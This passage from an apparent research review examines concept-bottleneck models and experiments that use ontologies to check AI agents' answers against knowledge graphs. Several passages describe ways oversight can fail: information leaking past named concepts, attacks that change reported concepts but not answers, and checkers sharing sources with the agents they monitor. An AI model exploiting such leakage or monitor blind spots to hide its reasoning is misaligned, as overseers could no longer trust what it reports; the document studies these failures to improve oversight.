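An unnamed channel restores the accuracy but can make the concepts irrelevant. Koh and colleagues warned that people cannot cleanly correct a single concept if the channel also carries information about it. To limit this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switched the channel off at random during training, so the model had to rely on the concepts wherever they sufficed. They also estimated how much of the model's predictive power came from the concepts. Corrections helped more when that share was high, and corrections have no effect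 when it is close to zero.

The channel can also show where a list is too short. On the clothing pictures, its output varied most for items that the concepts didn't distinguish, such as T-shirts and shirts, and hardly changed for trousers and dresses. In a hospital, a triage model might send Dev for immediate treatment even though no named concept justified it. If the software showed that the channel had changed the decision, the staff would have a reason to ask what their list was missing.

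*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept list with free text. A model that can read images writes several captions for each picture, software deletes the names of species and other categories, and a separate text classifier chooses an answer from the captions alone. This method identified 76.9% of the birds. The strongest models with concept lists reach 84–87%, but they use different image networks. A free-text note about Dev could mention that everyone in his flat has a headache, which a list of symptoms might not include.

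People can correct a caption by adding a phrase. In each of three datasets, adding one phrase raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong. But each added phrase was one the method had picked as typical of the correct class, so whoever added it needed to know the answer already. A person who knew only that a bird had a white belly might help much less.

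Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free by construction because the classifier never receives the picture. This prevents information from being hidden in the size of a score, and the captioning model is already trained, so training the classifier can't teach it to hide information in the captions. But the classifier may still rely on wording that a human reader would ignore. If the captioning model happened to use "perched" more often for one species, the classifier could learn that pattern, and the caption would still read like an ordinary description of a bird.

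### Reading the concepts is not enough

A list of sensible concepts beside each answer gives an overseer only weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. The model that named shapes from colour and size would have reported both accurately, though neither had much to do with the answer. Sinha and Zhang describe experiments in which concept models still produced a value for a concept after researchers covered the part of the picture that contained it. In other experiments they describe, attackers made small changes to the input that altered the reported concepts but not the final answer.

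An overseer can learn more by interfering with the model than by reading its concepts. She can replace the concept names with nonsense, switch off any unnamed channel, or correct a few entries and see whether the answers improve. She can also work out how accurate a model could be using only the true concepts. A model that does much better than that is using something else, which should worry her. These checks need cases where people know the true concepts, and a model might behave differently on a patient like Dev, whose condition was not among them.

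Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the rest from synthetic data. People can usually agree whether a bird has black wings, and the classifier answers only once. An AI agent that plans over many steps would need concepts such as "consent" or "acceptable risk", which are much harder to label, and would have many more opportunities to pass along information that bypasses them. Almudévar and colleagues traced leakage to training that rewards a concept score for matching its label and ignores whatever else the score contains. That cause doesn't depend on images, but these experiments don't show how large the leakage would be in such an agent.

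## Experiments on using an ontology to check an AI agent's answers

In many recent agent designs, the language model can reason in any terms, and the ontology sits outside it in a form that other software can read. Designers put the ontology in the prompt as background, build the agent's tools from it, or check the agent's answers against it. A hospital could let a model reason freely about Dev's headache and then compare its conclusion with an official list of conditions. But a checker that relies on the list can still reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

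### Three questions about Dublin

In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) studied agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts, such as "Dublin is a city", as links between things. The agent translates a question into a formal query, runs it and reports the result. The ontology-based checker tests only whether the query and the data it retrieves fit the ontology, and doesn't read the question.

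The paper illustrates the possible outcomes with a small invented ontology. In it, anything with a birth date is a person, no city is a person, and "birthplace" links a person to a place. The data include city populations, but the ontology has no entry for "population".

| Question | What the agent's query asks for | What the checker does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flags it, because a city can't have a birth date | Caught error |
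| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flags it, because the ontology doesn't declare "population" | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Passes it, because every type fits | Missed error |

The caught error would have been noticed anyway, because a query for Dublin's birth date returns nothing, but the query with the missed error returns a plausible list of people.

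### How often each outcome occurred

Orzechowski and colleagues then measured these outcomes on UniProt, a public database of proteins. They registered their main comparisons and statistical tests before running any test question, so they couldn't pick a favourable comparison afterwards. They compared ontologies from three sources:

- The curated ontology is the one UniProt's own experts publish.
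- The data-derived ontology is a summary of which classes and properties occur together in the data. It allows a pattern that occurs at least five times.
- The model-written ontologies came from Claude Opus 5.5, which worked from the same summary plus some sample entries. For some of them, the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, so that the model was less likely to recall UniProt's published ontology.

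Seven language models answered 210 questions three times each, with no ontology in the prompt. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the software could check, and 15.5% of those were wrong. The researchers also tried two checks that need no ontology. The first was to retry whenever a query returned nothing, and the second was to have a language model read the question and judge the answer.

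| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 1.1 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 2.3 |
| Model-written, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Model-written, three ordinary drafts | 6.7%, 8.6%, 43.4% | 3.2%, 6.6%, 24.3% | 2.1, 1.3, 1.8 |
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | about 24 |
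| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 2.5 |

By Bayes' rule, the last column is the first percentage divided by the second. A flag from the curated ontology raises the chance of an error only from 15.5% to 17.1%, which the researchers could not distinguish from random flagging. A flag from the data-derived check raises it to about 30%, but that check misses more than 90% of errors.

In this study, each flag made the agent retry once. Retries after curated flags, which came with a message naming the broken rule, corrected 28 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. The judge found about twice as many errors, but retries after its flags corrected 40 answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. The two methods had flagged a similar number of correct answers, so the agents apparently abandoned correct answers more readily when given the judge's written reasons than when given a message about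 a broken rule.

The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on whether the system blocks a flagged answer or asks for another attempt. The curated check flagged roughly 480 correct answers, and a system that blocked flagged answers would have withheld all of them. The median retry after a curated flag took about 66,000 tokens and 46 seconds.

The results differ when agents make more mistakes. On 170 human-written UniProt questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% correctly, and the curated check flagged 34.3% of its wrong answers and 11.7% of its correct ones. That is clearly better than chance, though the false-alarm rate is estimated from few correct answers. On similar questions about Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, the same kind of check did no better than chance.

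### Damaged queries

Because there were few real errors, Orzechowski and colleagues also deliberately added errors to correct queries. They invented identifiers, swapped items for others of the same or a different type, or changed the meaning while keeping the form, for example by replacing "minimum" with "maximum".

| Fault | Number | Query returned nothing | Caught by curated ontology | Caught by data-derived ontology |
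|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 2,986 | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Swap for a different type | 6,413 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
| Swap for the same type | 1,554 | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Change of meaning | 245 | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |

The masked model-written ontologies caught none of the 245 changes of meaning either. A query for the longest protein and a query for the shortest use the same classes and properties, so an ontology that permits one will normally permit the other. The judge, which could compare the query with the question, caught all 41 changes of meaning it examined. One ordinary model-written ontology caught about a quarter of the 245 but also flagged 29.4% of undamaged queries.

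The ontologies look far more useful when tested on the damaged queries than on the real answers. Most of the damaged queries returned nothing, whereas agents' own mistakes usually returned something plausible. On the damaged queries, retrying whenever the result was empty caught 79.2% of faults with no false alarms, which was more than any one ontology caught.

The registered comparisons used these damaged queries and their undamaged originals. The curated check flagged correct queries 8.6 percentage points more often than the data-derived check and 15.7 points more often than the masked model-written checks. Its detection rate for swaps between types was 22.3 points lower than the data-derived check's.

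The design favoured the data-derived ontology in two ways. The researchers built it from the same data they ran the checks on, so it could not flag any pattern that occurred at least five times. They also used its record of what occurs together to generate the swaps between types, so nearly all of those swaps produced patterns it didn't contain. On the subtler swaps, its advantage was too small to establish. An ontology summarising existing data would also accept any mistake repeated often enough in the data, and may reject a true but rare fact.

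### Undeclared terms and rules about missing facts

To find the cause of the false alarms, Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the curated ontology's rules in stages. With only the rules about classes, the check flagged 3.1% of wrong answers and 0.6% of correct ones. Adding rules about which kinds of thing a property can connect raised these figures to 8.0% and 8.8%. Also requiring the ontology to declare every term in the query raised them to 18.9% and 16.8%.

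Two annotators then examined 32 false alarms from four public graphs and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17, the ontology had no entry for a term that the data used, as with Dublin's population. The other 11 came from the closed-world assumption. For example, an ontology might have the rule that anything with a birth date is a person, while the database contains Mary's birth date but no statement that she is a person. Rules in such ontologies are usually written for the open-world assumption, under which software should infer that Mary is a person. The checker instead treats the missing statement as a violation.

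Many published ontologies are unsuited to checking an agent's answers because nobody has tested them against their own data. UniProt's ontology requires one property to have decimal values, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. Rhea's ontology omits four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in the data, and checking answers against it flagged 23% to 63% of the correct ones, depending on the model.

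Publishers could find such gaps by comparing the ontology with a summary of the data before each release, but fixing them isn't always simple. On a private graph whose data used different names from its ontology, an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms. The check then flagged a larger share of correct answers, up from 56–73% to 70–85% across six models, probably because more of the ontology's rules now applied.

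Maintaining the ontology better also wouldn't catch many of the missed errors. In a sample of 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, most of the errors the annotators agreed on involved a wrong route through the graph or a wrong filter. Almost none of them would have violated even a correct ontology. Similarly, a triage checker would accept "infection" for Dev.

Software generated the questions behind these results from seven templates, and only the UniProt comparisons were registered. The checks flagged about 60% of undamaged queries on average when DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the ontologies, compared with about 10% when Claude Opus 5.5 did.

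### Giving the ontology to the agent in advance

An ontology can also supply facts that a model lacks. Gemma-4-31B answered 15.7% of the UniProt questions correctly without an ontology, 44.4% with the curated one in its prompt and 52.7% with the data-derived one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6% correctly without an ontology, and its score hardly changed with either one.

Using the same ontology in the prompt and in the checker may make the check less effective. The check based on the curated ontology caught a share of wrong answers 14.3 percentage points lower when agents had read that ontology than when they had read the data-derived one. Krentsel and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with monitors that use the same sources as the system they monitor.

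Tuan and Sanyal (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*. They gave business agents 50 tasks in financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. Three models each attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. The conditions were no added information, plain paragraphs drawn from the ontology's source documents, the structured ontology, and the ontology with a quality check that could flag a response but not change it.

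Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 0.58 with no added information, 0.77 with the ontology, and 0.83 with the plain paragraphs. The gain from the ontology was more than twice as large in the Vietnamese industries as in the English-language ones, which suggests that the ontology helped most where the model's own knowledge was weakest. The difference between the ontology and the paragraphs was not statistically significant on any measure for this model, so the experiment supports giving agents the information but doesn't show that an ontology is a better format for it than paragraphs.

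Some scores were lower with the ontology. On a question about payment card security standards, the model scored 1.00 unaided and 0.42 with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added text displaced knowledge the model already had.

The first author built the platform that supplied the ontologies. The correct answers also came from those ontologies, so agents that had read them had in effect seen some of the marking scheme. A language model marked the agents' answers, and no human experts checked its marking. Tuan and Sanyal also propose checking agents' outputs against the ontology, but they hadn't built that check, so their results don't conflict with the false-alarm rates on UniProt.

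### Making the agent work through the ontology

An ontology has more influence when the agent can act only through it. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) turned a chemistry ontology into software tools. Their agent reads papers about making metal-organic polyhedra (cage-like molecules) and can record a fact only by calling one of these tools.

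In one example, a paper describes heating a mixture to "120 C". The agent entered "C" as the unit, and the tool rejected it and listed the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent then entered "degree Celsius", which the tool accepted. The agent's first entry had the right meaning, so it only had to change the wording. The problem would have been harder if the ontology had lacked a term for something the paper described.

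On 30 papers, 84.4% of the items the system recorded were correct (its precision), and it found 80.8% of the items it should have found (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.826. Without feedback about broken rules, F1 for the steps of each chemical procedure fell from 0.843 to 0.572, while scores for the other three categories barely changed.

The scoring explains part of that drop. An item counted only if a fixed query could retrieve it from the database in the ontology's format, so a correct fact in the wrong form counted as missing. The feedback certainly made the records more usable, but the test can't show whether the system also understood the papers better. The system also missed 282 of the 675 chemicals, although every chemical it recorded was correct. The Cambridge-led group that built the system also tested it, using one ontology and one set of papers. The group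 did not test what happens when the ontology changes.

*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Its agent answers questions about development statistics and air quality. The agent must first write a plan that refers to entries in the ontology. Software checks the plan and turns it into a database query. The agent can also ask for clarification or report that the data can't support an answer, and one of these was the right response to 150 of the 606 test requests.

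A model handled 51.4% of requests correctly on average with the ontology only in its prompt, and 95.9% when it had to work through a checked plan. The share of returned results that were wrong fell from 50.9% to 5.5%. These results are much better than those on UniProt, perhaps because the plan shapes the query from the start and the ontology was made for these databases. Accuracy was 87.5% when the system had to build and refine the ontology itself. Pan and colleagues tested their own system, and a related OpenAI model helped to construct the reference answers.

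### Letting agents propose new terms

The ontology in any of these designs can be revised. In Tuan and Sanyal's proposal, when an agent repeatedly encounters a concept that has no entry, it suggests one, experts review it, and the software adds it with a record of where it came from. In their survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division of labour, in which agents would propose and explain changes, while logical checks, tests on old cases and human reviewers would determine whether to accept them. The ontology would stay fixed between approvals, so people would still know which concepts were in use.

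Pan and colleagues tested part of this process by giving their system 22 pieces of confirmed feedback about the air-quality ontology. The system made every change correctly. It then passed all 29 tests in each of three sets, which covered the corrected behaviour, related requests and whether other answers had stayed the same. But each piece of feedback already named the faulty entry, the change needed and the evidence for it, so the system didn't have to notice that a concept was missing or work out what it should be.

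In *EvoOntology*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of finding improvements without a human reviewer. An agent studies records of earlier attempts, guesses which part of the ontology caused a failure and proposes an edit. Software then runs the same validation questions with and without the edit, and keeps the edit only if it raises the score by a set margin.

| Version, averaged over four models | Score on research in company filings |
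|---|---|
| No ontology | 69.5% |
| Initial ontology | 81.8% |
| After edits that passed the test | 89.5% |
| After accepting every edit | 78.3% |

Agents that accepted every edit to the ontology performed worse than agents that never edited it, which is good evidence that edits need some kind of gate. But this gate keeps edits that help a particular model score well, and a person might find the resulting ontology wrong or hard to follow. The ontologies also diverged, and each model scored at least 5.7 points lower with an ontology evolved for another model than with its own. A human reviewer might therefore have to choose between a vocabulary the models share and the best score for each model.

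There is less evidence that models can supply good new concepts. Sterling cites research in which language models wrote better ontologies than novice engineers but worse ones than experts, and could not organize well-structured gibberish into an ontology. Sterling infers that models depend on people having already described a subject thoroughly. *OntoExtend* (2026) describes an earlier project by Kholmska and colleagues in which people reviewed a model's extension of an ontology. The model made up standards and presented them as existing ones, and its extension was shallower than one that people had written. The fruit-fly agents that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely proposed useful terms either.

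None of these experiments covers the whole process, in which an agent notices a gap during its work, a person approves a new term, and the system handles later cases better. A test of the whole process would need to include bad proposals, to measure how often busy reviewers accept them. It would also have to record what happens to patients like Dev while a proposal is waiting.
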